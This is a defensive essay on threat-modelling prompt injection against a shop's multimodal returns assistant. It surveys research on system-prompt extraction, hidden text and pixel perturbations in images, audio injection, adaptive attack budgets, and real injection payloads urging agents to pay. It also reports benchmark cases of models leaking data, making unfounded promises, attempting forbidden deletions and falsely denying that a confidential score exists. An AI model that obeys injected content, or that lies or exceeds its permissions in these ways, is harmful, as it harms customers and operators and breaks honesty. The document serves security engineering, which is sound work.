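*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) defines only two assets, the integrity of consequential actions, such as payments and emails, and the confidentiality of data the agent can reach. The paper calls it a content failure when a chatbot says something harmful and an authorisation failure when an agent does something harmful, which directs attention to who approved the action. As Pai and Xian put it, "authentication is not authorization", so a customer who is logged in may still have no right to cancel her neighbour's order.

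The threat model must also specify whether a blocked attempt counts as a violation. If the language model requests a $400 refund and the tool rejects it, the shop loses nothing and the integrity of its actions holds. But the model has still violated precedence or a business rule, and the shop will want to know, so rejected requests should be logged separately.

Most violations may not involve a forbidden action. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) reports tests of 19 models on simulated office work, with the final grading done by hand. Models acted against policy in 13 runs, nearly always by attempting the same forbidden deletion. In 249 runs, sensitive data went to the wrong audience, and 18 of the 19 models made this mistake at least once. Another 93 runs contained promises with no basis, including one in which a model told a customer that the finance department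 had approved a full refund. A company that monitored only its tools would have missed almost all of these violations. The totals depend on which tasks the benchmark contains, so they are not rates for real deployments.

Disclosure is also harder to spot in a transcript than a wrong payment. Pai and Xian describe a caller who gets the agent to read back protected contact details and then asks for an improper transfer. If the agent refuses the transfer, a judge may pass the conversation because it ended well, even though the agent has already disclosed the details. For the shop, disclosure occurs as soon as an address leaves in any reply, email or image link, whatever happens next.

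Relying on the model to withhold private data gives uneven protection. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) reports tests on a simulated banking assistant. An injected request that left out the password succeeded 93% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 55% against a Llama 4 model. A request for the password alone failed against every model except Llama 4. These models are also old, but the pattern should worry the shop, which stores few passwords and many home addresses.

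Photos can expose people other than the user. A courier's delivery photo can show a neighbour's face, a car's number plate or a parcel addressed to someone else. These people are not the shop's customers and did not agree to appear in its records, so the entry for user data should cover anyone a file identifies.

### Whether the system prompt is a secret

In its 2025 entry on system prompt leakage, OWASP tells developers not to treat the prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. If a prompt contains a password, the mistake was putting it there. If it contains the only rule about who may do what, the application relies on a language model for authorisation, which is a weakness even if nobody reads the rule. OWASP adds that attackers can almost certainly work out many of a prompt's restrictions by using the application and observing its responses, without seeing the exact wording.

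One example in the same entry fits awkwardly with this. A bank chatbot's prompt mentions a $5,000 daily transaction limit, which OWASP treats as confidential because attackers who learn of it could get round it. But knowing a limit doesn't help anyone exceed it unless the model is the only thing enforcing it. Enforcing the limit in code leaves a smaller problem. A customer who learns that the returns assistant can refund up to $100 on its own will claim $95, and may do so repeatedly, so the refund tool needs to add up past refunds as well as check each one.

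OWASP's August 2026 edition widened the category and renamed it Hidden Context Exposure (OWASP, 2026). According to Invicti, a web security company, the category moved from seventh place to eighth and now covers any hidden operational context. An SC World article produced in partnership with OWASP lists system prompts, developer instructions, tool schemas (the tool descriptions) and policy information, all of which developers should assume people can discover. Its wording is slightly milder than the 2025 text, since it says hidden context should not be the *sole* control for authorisation or policy. By that standard, the shop may state the $100 limit in the prompt so that the assistant can explain it to customers, provided the tool also enforces it.

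The wider category suits applications with tools. SecureFlag, a security training company, describes an attacker who extracts only the tool schemas. He gets no password and breaks no policy, but he learns each tool's name and the details it takes, which gives him specific targets for an injection. The returns assistant's hidden context also holds order records, so leaking it can expose someone's address.

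Extracting a prompt does not require special access. *Just Ask* (2026), a study of automated agents that extract the system prompts of leading models, assumes an attacker who knows only that a language model sits behind a chat interface. He can send text, read the replies and try repeatedly until cost or rate limits stop him. The researchers accepted an extraction when repeated attempts gave stable results and different methods produced similar text. This test is sensible when nobody outside the company has the original prompt, but a model that invented the same plausible prompt every time would pass it. OWASP's references also link to several public collections of leaked prompts, including one for ChatGPT. Attackers can also use files, as researchers did when they extracted personal data from a system prompt with images.

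*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) tests an existing extraction attack on prompts at five levels of complexity. As the prompts became longer and more structured, the attack did worse on all five measures of how faithfully it recovered them. It also did worse when the application processed the model's output before showing it, particularly at recovering exact sentences. So the extraction rate for a two-line prompt is a poor guide to the rate for a long prompt with tool descriptions. However, an attacker may not need exact sentences, since a rough paraphrase of the refund rules would be enough for someone hoping to cheat the shop.

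Operators still have legitimate reasons to keep prompts private. A good prompt may take months of trial and error to write, and a competitor who obtains it can use it without doing that work. OWASP's security argument does not cover this loss, which falls only on the operator. Some business rules also lose their value once people know them. If the shop gives extra scrutiny to anyone with more than three returns in a month, a cheat who learns this will stop at three.

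Secrecy may also slow attackers down. When Nakash and colleagues removed the component of their attacker that studied the airline's policy, its success rate against GPT-4o fell from 70% to 55%. With neither planning nor knowledge of the policy, the attacker still succeeded in 42.5% of attempts. The reduction is real, but it comes from 20 scenarios and one old model. The simulated customers in *TACT-Bench* never saw the policy either, although the people who wrote their stories knew which request would break it. A shop benefits even less from secrecy, because most of its returns policy is on its website.

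An assistant trying to keep a secret can commit a different violation by lying about it. In the enterprise benchmark, 12 of the 19 models told a customer the confidential score that estimated how likely the customer's account was to renew. Some models instead falsely told the customer that no such score existed. An operator who wants an assistant to withhold information should have it decline to answer and check that it does not deny the information exists.

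The practical course for the shop is to keep the prompt private, which takes little effort, while making sure that its publication would be embarrassing at worst. A developer can read the whole input, including tool descriptions, as though it were about to be published, and move out anything that would cause harm. For example, the threshold for extra scrutiny belongs in a fraud system whose rules the model never receives. The developer then makes a short list of whatever remains confidential, and a violation occurs when an item on that list is disclosed. Extracting the instruction to be friendly is not a violation, because it harms no one.

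### Sorting the rules by what one violation costs

Each rule in the system prompt can now be placed according to how much harm a single violation would do, because a model that obeys a rule 99 times in 100 is good enough for some rules and not nearly good enough for others. Suppose the shop's prompt now contains several ordinary rules besides its original two.

| Rule | Cost of one violation | Where the rule belongs |
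|---|---|---|
| No refund above $100 without staff approval | Up to the price of the order, with little chance of recovery | In the refund tool, which looks for an approval that staff recorded |
| No disclosure of other customers' data | A stranger has someone's address for good | In the look-up tool, which returns only the signed-in customer's orders |
| Email only the customer | The same, or a hostile message in the shop's name | In the email tool, which fills in the address itself |
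| Refund only goods that arrived damaged | At most $100, once the refund tool has its limit | In the prompt, with a cap on refunds per customer and staff checks on a sample |
| Describe the returns policy accurately | A misled customer, and perhaps a promise the shop has to honour | In approved text that the harness inserts |
| Be friendly and keep replies short | An awkward reply | In the prompt |

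The evidence that code enforces rules better than a prompt does is reasonable but not overwhelming. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a system that checks each tool call against fixed rules, with a small open model on a standard set of injection attacks. Progent cut the attacks' average success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed with the defence in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. They describe the result as one small data point on a weak model. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared two designs for customer-support agents over 703 conversations. One put all the rules in a fixed prompt, and in the other the surrounding software kept track of the policy and changed the prompt to match. GPT-4o-mini with the second design followed business rules better than the larger GPT-4o did with the first.

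The fixed checks in Hashemi Rad and colleagues' simulated shop were less impressive, reducing the average failure rate only from 39% to 31%. They compared each proposed action with the database and earlier tool results, so they could miss a violation that was evident only in the conversation. They also could not help when an agent refused a legitimate request, which counts as a failure in that study. A second model that read the conversation and checked each action did about as well, at 30%. The $100 limit suits a fixed check because the tool needs only the amount and the approval record. A fixed check is poorly suited to judging whether a lamp arrived broken, so the shop limits how much a wrong answer can cost and lets staff look at some of the photos.

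Code is also less effective at controlling what the assistant says than what it does. Narisetty and colleagues note that most systems of this kind control actions well but handle leaks poorly. It is hard to write a check that recognises an address in every form a reply might give it, including when it is split across several replies. Restricting the look-up tool avoids this problem, because the model cannot disclose an order record that it never received.

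The rule about tone of voice can stay in the prompt, since an assistant apologising twice does too little harm to justify building a tool to prevent it. That would change if the shop began to use the assistant for complaints about injuries. The wording of an apology could then matter in a lawsuit, and the rule about friendliness would need approved text as well.

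## Deciding who the adversary is and what they can alter

A refund tool that rejects anything above $100 stops a dishonest customer from taking $400, but it doesn't stop a stranger from getting an honest customer's home address. For each violating event on the shop's list, the threat model therefore has to identify a person who could cause it and state that person's relation to the conversation, what they can alter and what they get back.

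### Four positions

One adversary is the dishonest customer, who types the messages, chooses the files, reads every reply and can start again when an attempt fails. He threatens the shop's money, business rules and hidden context, and also the developer's usage rules if he wants forbidden output. He can get at other customers' data only if the tools can reach it from his account. He needs to hide instructions only from staff, so a photo with huge printed lettering may suit him as well as a subtle one.

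A third party reaches the assistant through someone else's session. For example, a seller might plant instructions in a receipt that an honest customer later uploads. He doesn't know what she will ask, and he receives nothing unless the application sends him something, such as an email or a request to his web server. But the assistant is handling her orders and has her address in its input, so he threatens her data and the actions taken on her behalf. He can also do harm without receiving anything. A seller who wants to avoid returns could use the receipt to make the assistant refuse a valid refund.

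Some applications put several people in one conversation. Suppose the shop let sellers join a customer's conversation to settle disputes. A seller could read the replies and adjust his next message, as a user can, but he would have no right to see the customer's address or approve anything for her. If the harness sent everybody's messages under the user role, the model could tell the participants apart only by the names in the text. The assets at risk are the participants' data and the integrity of actions, since the model might take one person's "yes" for another's. The returns assistant has no such conversations, although a voice message can raise a similar problem when a second person speaks in the background.

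Insiders and suppliers act before the conversation starts, and a single change they make can affect every customer. A staff member might edit the system prompt or an order record. A supplier might ship a tool that does more than its description states. Insiders and suppliers can violate text integrity most directly.

Some attackers pose as suppliers. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) describes a campaign that used roughly 7,600 fraudulent GitHub repositories to spread malware. More than 800 of them were disguised as add-on skills or tool servers for AI agents. Palmer (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* that the security company ESET also found a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets.

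Planning only for the dishonest customer is not enough, even if he controls the most, because a safeguard that stops him can be useless against another adversary or even make things worse.

| Safeguard | Dishonest customer | Third party's file in an honest customer's session | Another participant in the conversation | Insider or supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up tool returns only the signed-in customer's orders | Protects other customers | Leaves her own data exposed | Leaves her data exposed | Fails if he can edit the tool |
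| Email tool fills in the customer's address | Prevents emails to strangers | Closes one route for stolen data | Little use, since he reads the replies | Fails if he can edit the tool |
| Preview of what the model receives | Useless, since he made the file | Helps if she looks closely | Helps if she looks closely | Useless |
| Suspending an account after repeated attempts | Slows him down | Punishes the victim | May punish the wrong person | No effect |
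| Staff approval above $100 | Works unless the photo fools staff too | Works for large refunds | Works for large refunds | Fails if he is the approver |

The positions also differ in what counts as a violation. The assistant is supposed to do what customers ask within the shop's rules, so granting a customer's request is a violation only if it breaks those rules. The assistant should not take instructions from a receipt, so if a sentence printed on one leads it to send an email, that is a violation even if the email is harmless and the customer could have requested it herself.

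For the same reason, test results for an adversary in one position are weak evidence about an adversary in another. Hashemi Rad and colleagues' simulated customers lied in their own conversations, so their success rates cannot be used to estimate how often a doctored receipt would misdirect an honest customer's session.

### The third party, from 2023 to 2026

Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, describe an attacker who is a third party to the conversation. The user is honest, and nobody has tampered with the chatbot. The attacker prepares an image or recording and gets the user to ask the chatbot about it, but does not see or control what the user types before or after that. Isolating the chatbot from the internet does not prevent the attack, because the user supplies the file. The researchers suggest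 that the file could be a photo in a job applicant's CV, a picture in a marketing email or a WhatsApp voice message.

They altered each file in small steps until the model, when asked to describe it, produced a reply they had chosen. They proposed preparing the file against a set of plausible questions, since an attacker in this position cannot know exactly what the user will ask. In some demonstrations the reply was the goal, such as a message directing the user to a phishing site. In others the reply contained an instruction, for example to talk like a pirate. The harness resends earlier replies, so the model received the instruction as part of its own previous output and followed it in later replies. It could still answer questions about the picture.

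The demonstrations had serious limits. The researchers attacked two small open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT, and had their weights. They reported examples but no success rates, and did not restrict how much they changed each file. The user could see the instruction in the model's first reply. Simpler methods, such as writing the instruction legibly in the picture or speaking it in the recording, failed on these models, though the researchers thought they might work on models trained to read text in images.

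Riley Goodside's off-white lettering worked on GPT-4 later the same year. A study of medical scans by Clusmann and colleagues, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, then tested printed text on a larger scale, with 594 attacks on four models (Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core). The images contained instructions that a human observer would not readily notice. All four models, which were among the leading ones at the time, were susceptible, and the attacks required no access to their weights. Here the doctor is the honest user, and the adversary is anyone who can write on the image before the model receives it. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the study does not establish today's failure rate.

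More recently, the AI security company DeepKeep claims to have attacked assistants that fetch the image themselves. According to IT-Online, it hid instructions in a picture in a public code repository, and a developer then asked a model to build a feature by referring to that repository. In one test the developer wanted a basic information page, and the model also added a member login system with administrator credentials for the attacker. DeepKeep names GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 as susceptible. IT-Online gives no success rates, and DeepKeep has a commercial interest in the finding, so the report is weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed. In the attack it describes, the user never handles the hostile file, just as the customer never handles the courier's photo.

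The attacker in Chen and colleagues' tests of commercial voice agents held the same position, with altered recordings in place of pictures.

### What an attacker can do to a picture or a recording

The easiest alteration is to write readable text in the picture. It requires an image editor, or a pen and paper in front of the camera, and no knowledge of the model. People looking at the picture will notice large, clear lettering, but they can miss text that is tiny or nearly the colour of its background. DeepKeep reports that slanted lettering got past OCR scanners while the models could still read it, so a shop that relies on OCR to find hidden instructions should include slanted text in its tests.

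A second method changes pixels throughout the picture by amounts too small to see. Researchers usually limit these changes with a maximum-change bound, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the list of changes to the picture's values, ‖δ‖∞ is the largest of them, and ε is the limit. A colour picture normally stores three values for each pixel (red, green and blue) on a scale from 0 to 255. A common choice of ε is 8/255, or eight steps on that scale, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The bound doesn't limit how many values change, so the attacker may alter all 338,688 values in a picture of 336 by 336 pixels. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) explains other bounds, such as L0, which limits how many values change but lets each change be large.

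NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* gives an example in which the attacker could alter a picture of a red traffic light but not the question that went with it (should I stop or go?). The attacker had full access to the model, a small open one called PaliGemma 2, and made small changes to the pixels to raise the model's score for "go" and lower its score for "stop". "Go" was ahead by the eighth step, and after twenty steps it led by 13.7 to 5.6. The same procedure could also produce "eject", an answer that the designers of a driving system might never have planned for.

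This matters to the shop because the picture contained no instruction. The returns assistant also answers roughly the same question about each photo, which is whether the goods are damaged. An attacker who can change that answer from "no" to "yes" does not need to mention refunds, so a filter that searches for injected commands would find nothing. Few people would notice such a picture. The attacker does need control of the whole file, and in NVIDIA's example he also had the model's weights and the exact prompt, which a customer would not normally have.

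Research papers limit how much an image may change as a substitute for the condition that nobody notices, but threat models often copy this bound as though it described the attacker's abilities. The condition makes sense for a third party, whose picture has to get past an honest customer, and perhaps for a dishonest customer whose photos staff will check. If nobody looks at the photos, a customer can change his own as much as he likes, and a shop that assumes a limit of 8/255 for him is testing against a weaker attacker than the one it faces. Bagdasaryan and colleagues set no bound, yet some of their changes affected only an unimportant part of the picture and looked like a processing fault.

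An attacker often controls only one area of what the model receives. In NVIDIA's example, an assistant operates a computer by looking at screenshots, and an advertiser controls only the banner on a web page. The attacker can optimise the pixels in that patch and has less reason to keep the changes small, since people expect advertisements and stickers to look odd. NVIDIA also built a patch on a white square to imitate a physical sticker, but found it too brittle to be likely to work in the real world because success depended on exact placement, lighting, shadows and camera noise. Attackers can prepare a patch to tolerate some of that variation, so one sticker's failure is weak evidence that others would fail.

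Plain writing is probably the more practical choice for an attacker who can alter only the physical scene, because a model that reads photographed text has to cope with odd angles and poor light. The T-shirt whose printed code led a model to generate a program is a mild example. An attacker targeting the returns assistant could tape a notice beside a front door, where the driver's delivery photo will include it. This takes no account, file or technical skill. The driver and the neighbours can read the notice, but they have no reason to connect it with a shop's refund software.

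With sound, the attacker can speak near the microphone or alter a recording. Speaking requires only being within earshot. Other people will normally hear the speech, but Liu and colleagues found that they may not understand it. Altering a recording requires access to the file and, for the subtle methods, to the target model or a similar one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues altered a recording to make PandaGPT keep mentioning Italy. The shop transcribes voice messages, so its main concern is spoken words that end up in the transcript, where staff can at least read them.

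Researchers have studied audio much less than images and video. Of the 65 studies whose experiments Jain and colleagues tabulate, 58 involve images or video and 9 involve audio. A shortage of published audio attacks is therefore poor evidence that audio is safe.

### How likely each attack is

A list of everything an attacker could do doesn't show which attacks are likely. For the 2026 edition of OWASP's list of risks, practitioners voted prompt injection the most serious risk, as they had for both earlier editions. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP then compared the vote with 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have fallen outside the top ten. It stayed first because the vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

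OWASP attributes the small number of publicly recorded prompt injection attacks to a "defense effect", meaning that teams work hard to prevent them, so few successful ones reach a public database. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP as saying that "the public count understates the risk".

The defences may be working, but Invicti goes further than the data allows when it tells readers that low incident counts mean they are. The counts would be equally low if attackers seldom tried, if victims failed to notice, or if nobody reported the losses. Vulnerability databases mainly collect flaws in products, and a shop that paid a fraudulent refund would have little reason to submit a report. Some injections could also go uncounted, because one that ends in a data leak might be classified as a leak.

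The idea that strong defences explain the small number of recorded incidents is weakest for images and audio. Invicti itself describes injection through images, audio and video as "mostly undefended". If that is right, either attackers are not yet using these routes much, or the victims don't realise what happened. The shop's own logs of blocked and suspicious requests would help it tell which, but OWASP's figures wouldn't help with this.

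The comparison is also a reason to consider risks that need no adversary. Voters ranked misinformation, meaning false or unsupported output that people or programs rely on, near the bottom, but it is near the top when risks are ranked by incidents. The returns assistant may well promise refunds it shouldn't more often by mistake than because someone tricked it.

Most reports of criminal activity concern text on web pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes searches by Google and the security company Forcepoint. Google scanned an archive that gathers 2–3 billion web pages a month and found that injected instructions in its malicious category increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Many other injected instructions were pranks or attempts to influence summaries. Forcepoint looked for pages containing stock phrases common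 in such attacks. Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint thought that templates shared across several sites suggested organised tooling.

Some of the attempts were plainly meant to steal. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that Forcepoint identified ten new injected texts, one of which gave a payment link, a fixed amount of $5,000 and full instructions for an agent able to pay. The presence of such text on a web page does not show that a theft succeeded.

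SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* covers a case that came closer. Zscaler, another security company, found a site offering a software library, with hidden text telling AI agents to pay a small licence fee in cryptocurrency. Its researchers tested an agent on the site in an isolated environment with 26 different models, and four made the payment. The attacker's real account had received some money, but never the amount the site requested, so there is no sign that an agent in real use had paid. Zscaler suspects that the attacker kept the fee to a few dollars to stay under agents' spending limits. An attacker who claims $95 from the returns assistant is using the same reasoning.

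Criminals are also discussing the subject more. Bitsight, which monitors underground forums, counted 67% more mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and a common protocol for connecting tools between February and August 2026, Help Net Security reported. Jailbreaking was still the biggest AI topic on those forums. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Proofpoint found sellers advertising injection tools by subscription on closed forums. Mentions and advertisements measure interest but don't show how many buyers succeed.

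None of these cases involved a doctored photo, a voice message or a sign in the street. The searches were very unlikely to find one, because Forcepoint searched for phrases and an instruction drawn in a picture contains no searchable text. The shop has good evidence that criminals try indirect injection in text and several demonstrations that media can carry it, but almost no evidence about how often criminals use media this way.

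The shop still has to rank its adversaries. The dishonest customer comes first, because he already has an account, collects the refund himself and can often succeed just by lying. Third parties rank lower for now, but someone who could replace photos on the courier's site would reach many honest customers at once. The tools also need limits even if an attack seems unlikely. OWASP (2026) quotes Steve Wilson, the founder of its list, advising organisations to assume that AI will sometimes be fooled and to put enforceable controls on what it can reach and do.

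### The adversary lines for the returns assistant

The shop's engineers can now replace "users may send malicious images" with the entries below. They still need to add how much each adversary knows about the model and how many attempts each can make.

- **Dishonest customer.** He controls his messages and every file he uploads, with no limit on how much he changes a picture. He reads all replies. He wants refunds he isn't owed, or other people's data. The shop expects him regularly.
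- **Maker of a file that an honest customer passes on.** This is typically a seller who supplies a receipt. He controls the page and its text layer, and he sees no replies. He wants the assistant to refuse valid refunds or to send him the customer's details. The shop considers this possible and has no recorded case.
- **Person at the delivery address.** Anyone near the door can put readable text in the courier's photo but cannot edit the file. He sees no replies unless he is also the customer. The shop considers this unlikely, though it costs him almost nothing.
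- **Person who can change files on the courier's site.** He can alter any pixel of any delivery photo, in many customers' sessions. He sees no replies but could receive data through an email or a web request. The shop considers this unlikely and potentially its worst loss of user data, and it will revise the estimate when the courier explains who has access.
- **Person within earshot of a voice message.** He can add speech that the transcript attributes to the customer. Most cases will be accidents.
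- **Insider or supplier.** Staff and contractors can alter the system prompt, the tools or the order records, and the makers of installed software can alter whatever that software handles. One change can affect every customer. The shop considers this unlikely in any given month and severe.

The engineers also record two exclusions. They leave tampering with the model during training to the contract with the developer. They don't list other participants in a conversation as adversaries, because each conversation has only one customer, but they would need to add them if the shop let sellers join.

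## Setting the adversary's knowledge and effort

The shop's list of adversaries is still missing what each person knows about the assistant and how much effort he can put into attacking it, and both can change a test result greatly. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with doctored pictures. They obtained the tool call they wanted 6% of the time with one try at each task and 47% of the time with up to 1,600 tries, so either figure is misleading without the number of tries.

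### What the adversary knows

An adversary with white-box access has the model's weights, so he can run the model himself and calculate gradients, which show how to change each pixel to make a chosen output more likely. An adversary with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) split black-box access further by whether the attacker sees the probabilities behind a reply or only its text. Jain and colleagues add a grey-box level for an attacker who knows part of the system, such as a publicly available image encoder. Of the 65 studies they tabulate, 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box and 4 grey-box, and 9 mix the levels.

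The shop can decide which level of access to assume by checking how its model is distributed. If anyone can download the weights, it has to assume white-box access. If the model runs only on its developer's servers, customers have black-box access and see only finished replies. Researchers often justify white-box tests as a way to find the worst case, but a particular test may not find it. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient methods still unreliable for text, where replacing one word can change a model's behaviour unpredictably, and they generally recommend other methods.

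The adversary may also have the system prompt. *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) measured how much that helps. The researchers attacked two agents of their own, one for recipes and one for poems, each on two open models. They first prepared the attack using a system prompt that GPT-4 had guessed from a description of the agent's job, then repeated the work with the real prompt. Using the real prompt raised the success rate by an average of 3 percentage points in three of the four combinations and lowered it by 9 points in the other, so it made no difference on average over all four. Nakash and colleagues saw a larger effect when they hid an airline's policy from their attacker, which still succeeded 55% of the time. The shop should assume that every adversary has its system prompt. This adds little work, because the shop already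 writes the prompt as though someone will publish it.

A dishonest customer writes the request that accompanies his photo, so he knows it. A third party has to guess it, which is difficult with a general-purpose assistant but easy with the shop's, since nearly everyone who sends the shop a photo of a broken lamp wants a refund.

Security engineers conventionally assume that the attacker knows how the system works, following Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. Nasr and colleagues show how much this knowledge can matter with MELON, a defence that runs the model a second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the model makes the same tool call again. On an open Llama model, an automated attacker that knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one that knew exactly how it worked succeeded 95% of the time. Secrecy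 helped a little, but MELON gave little protection even against the uninformed attacker.

### What the adversary can spend

Published tests usually measure effort in queries, or inputs sent to the model under attack. Limits per test case include 64 tries in *BrowseSafe++* (2026), which tests agents that browse the web, 320 in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), 800 for Nasr and colleagues' automated search and 1,600 for Chen, Tsai and colleagues. A single success rate doesn't show how many tries the attacker had, so *Agent Swarms* reports the share of test cases that resist the first *k* tries. With that measure, the shop could report that its assistant resisted the first 150 tries at an attack but failed before the 320th.

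The way an attacker uses his attempts also matters. *AutoPI* (2026) describes one strategy that makes a starting attack and then tries each of 132 known techniques once, for 133 attempts. A longer version follows each failure with three variations, for up to 529 attempts. Another strategy ignores the catalogue and refines the starting attack up to 600 times. Refinement succeeds more often and better imitates an attacker who needs only one method that works. Trying the whole catalogue covers more kinds of weakness, so it suits a team that wants to know where its application is weak.

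Comparing attacks at a single budget can also mislead. *Divide and Inject* (2026) compared two adaptive methods, giving each the same number of candidate attacks. One finished with a success rate of 61.4% and the other with 32.8%, but on GPT-4.1 the method that finished lower was ahead early in the search. The more successful method also used much longer inputs, so the two did not use equal time or money.

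The attacker's ability to adapt usually matters more than the exact number of attempts. An adaptive attacker reads the reply to each failed attempt and changes the next one. *BrowseSafe++* reports tests of seven agents on 1,024 tasks. Fixed injections succeeded on 0.49–4.00% of the tasks. When an attacker could revise each injection, for up to 64 attempts, the rates rose to 30.66–95.41%. Attacks that had to change something in an application succeeded less often than attacks that only had to change the agent's answer (29% versus 81% against GPT-5.5). This suggests that the returns assistant is more likely to say something false than to issue a refund nobody requested.

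A thief would measure the effort of an attack in money. *SecPO* (2026), which proposes a way to train models against injection, reports the cost of adaptive text attacks with up to 800 tries on each of 80 test cases. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attacks succeeded in 90% of cases, and a successful attack cost $2.68 on average. Against GPT-5.5, they succeeded in 11.3% of cases, and a successful attack cost $8.64 on average.

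Those averages leave out the failures. If every failed attack used all 800 queries at the same price per query, the attacker would have spent roughly $6 per success against Gemini 3.1 Pro and $340 against GPT-5.5. Someone seeking a $95 refund would make a profit against Gemini 3.1 Pro and a large loss against GPT-5.5. The attacker could improve the odds of a profit by giving up early, since half of the successful attacks on GPT-5.5 needed 29 queries or fewer, or by reusing one successful attack many times.

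### Four requirements for a practical visual attack

Chen, Tsai and colleagues, who are a different team from the Chen and colleagues who studied audio, wanted to know what an outsider can do with a picture alone. In their threat model, an agent receives an instruction from its user and a picture from somewhere else. The attacker controls only the picture. He can send pictures to the agent and read its responses, but his method does not rely on the system prompt, the harness or the chat history. They set four requirements for a practical attack:

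- **A realistic request.** The user asks something specific about the picture, so the attacker's instruction has to compete with a real task.
- **Only the picture.** The attacker changes nothing else that the model receives.
- **A goal the attacker chose.** The agent must do something particular and harmful, such as make a certain tool call. A confused or less accurate answer doesn't count.
- **Black-box success.** The attack must work on leading commercial models without their weights, gradients or probabilities.

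They found that earlier research had relaxed at least one requirement or no longer worked on current models. In most jailbreak studies, the user is the attacker and writes the request. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2025) sent GPT-4 Turbo a picture with no request and got their chosen output in up to 64% of attempts, while keeping the text in the picture hard for people to see. Wang and colleagues' CrossInject method altered both the picture and the user's typed command. In their own comparison, an existing method that altered only the picture never succeeded.

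Other methods had different limits. The attacks in a 2023 study by Carlini and colleagues and in Image Hijacks needed the model's weights. Self-interpreting images could slant an answer or add a web address to it, but did not work on leading commercial models. ARGUS is mainly a defence and was tested without a realistic request. Pop-up attacks drew agents that operate computers towards a particular item on the screen, a narrower goal than an arbitrary tool call. The closest predecessors were ARE and CoTTA, which change a picture's pixels, and VPI-Bench, which puts written instructions on the screen. All three reported success against black-box models.

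| Earlier work | Realistic request | Only the picture | Exact goal chosen by attacker | Works on black-box models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual jailbreaks (a group of studies) | No | No | No | Varies |
| Carlini and colleagues' 2023 attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Self-interpreting images | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Image Hijacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nagaraja and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No |
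| ARGUS | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| CrossInject | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Pop-up attacks | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| ARE | Yes | Yes | Yes | Claimed, but failed in the new tests |
| CoTTA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Claimed, but failed in the new tests |
| VPI-Bench | Yes | Yes | Yes | Claimed, but failed in the new tests |

The last column is the most debatable, because it reflects the judgement of researchers proposing a rival method. Nagaraja and colleagues did attack a black-box model, though an old one. The VPI-Bench method also had some success in the new tests, including an 18% rate for tool calls on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other columns describe how each experiment worked, and the shop can use them to quickly assess any claim about image attacks. For instance, a 64% success rate with no competing request is weak evidence of how well an attack would work in a photo that arrives with a customer's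 question.

### What up to 1,600 tries achieved

Chen, Tsai and colleagues tested three commercial models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and three open ones. Each of their main scenarios had 100 tasks built from scanned documents, with a question about each document.

In one scenario, the system prompt contained a fictional person's private details and an instruction not to reveal them. The attacker had to extract a particular detail, such as a health condition. In the other, the model had a tool that it was supposed to use only if the user's request required it, and the attacker had to trigger it. This attack succeeded only if the model called the exact tool with the exact arguments in its native format, so a response that only described making the call did not count.

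The attack was an adaptive search over text written in the picture. In each round, a language model proposed 32 versions of the text. The software placed each version on the picture and sent it to the target with the user's question, and another language model scored the replies from 1 to 10. The next round started from the best version. The search stopped when an attack worked or after 50 rounds (1,600 queries). Ordinary code, not a language model, decided whether the final attack had succeeded.

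The researchers compared this search with three attacks that used gradients from models whose weights were available, in the hope that the finished pictures would also work on the targets. ARE and an attack of the team's own design failed every time on all six models. CoTTA reached at most 1% for private details and 10% for tool calls. They also made single attempts with written instructions. One set used plain instructions in the style of VPI-Bench, and another used a library of wordings that had worked before. The tool-call results were:

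| Model | One try, plain instruction | One try, with the library | Adaptive search, up to 1,600 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 6% | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 6% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 75% | 85% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24% | 85% | 96% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0% | 82% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 1% | 51% | 85% |

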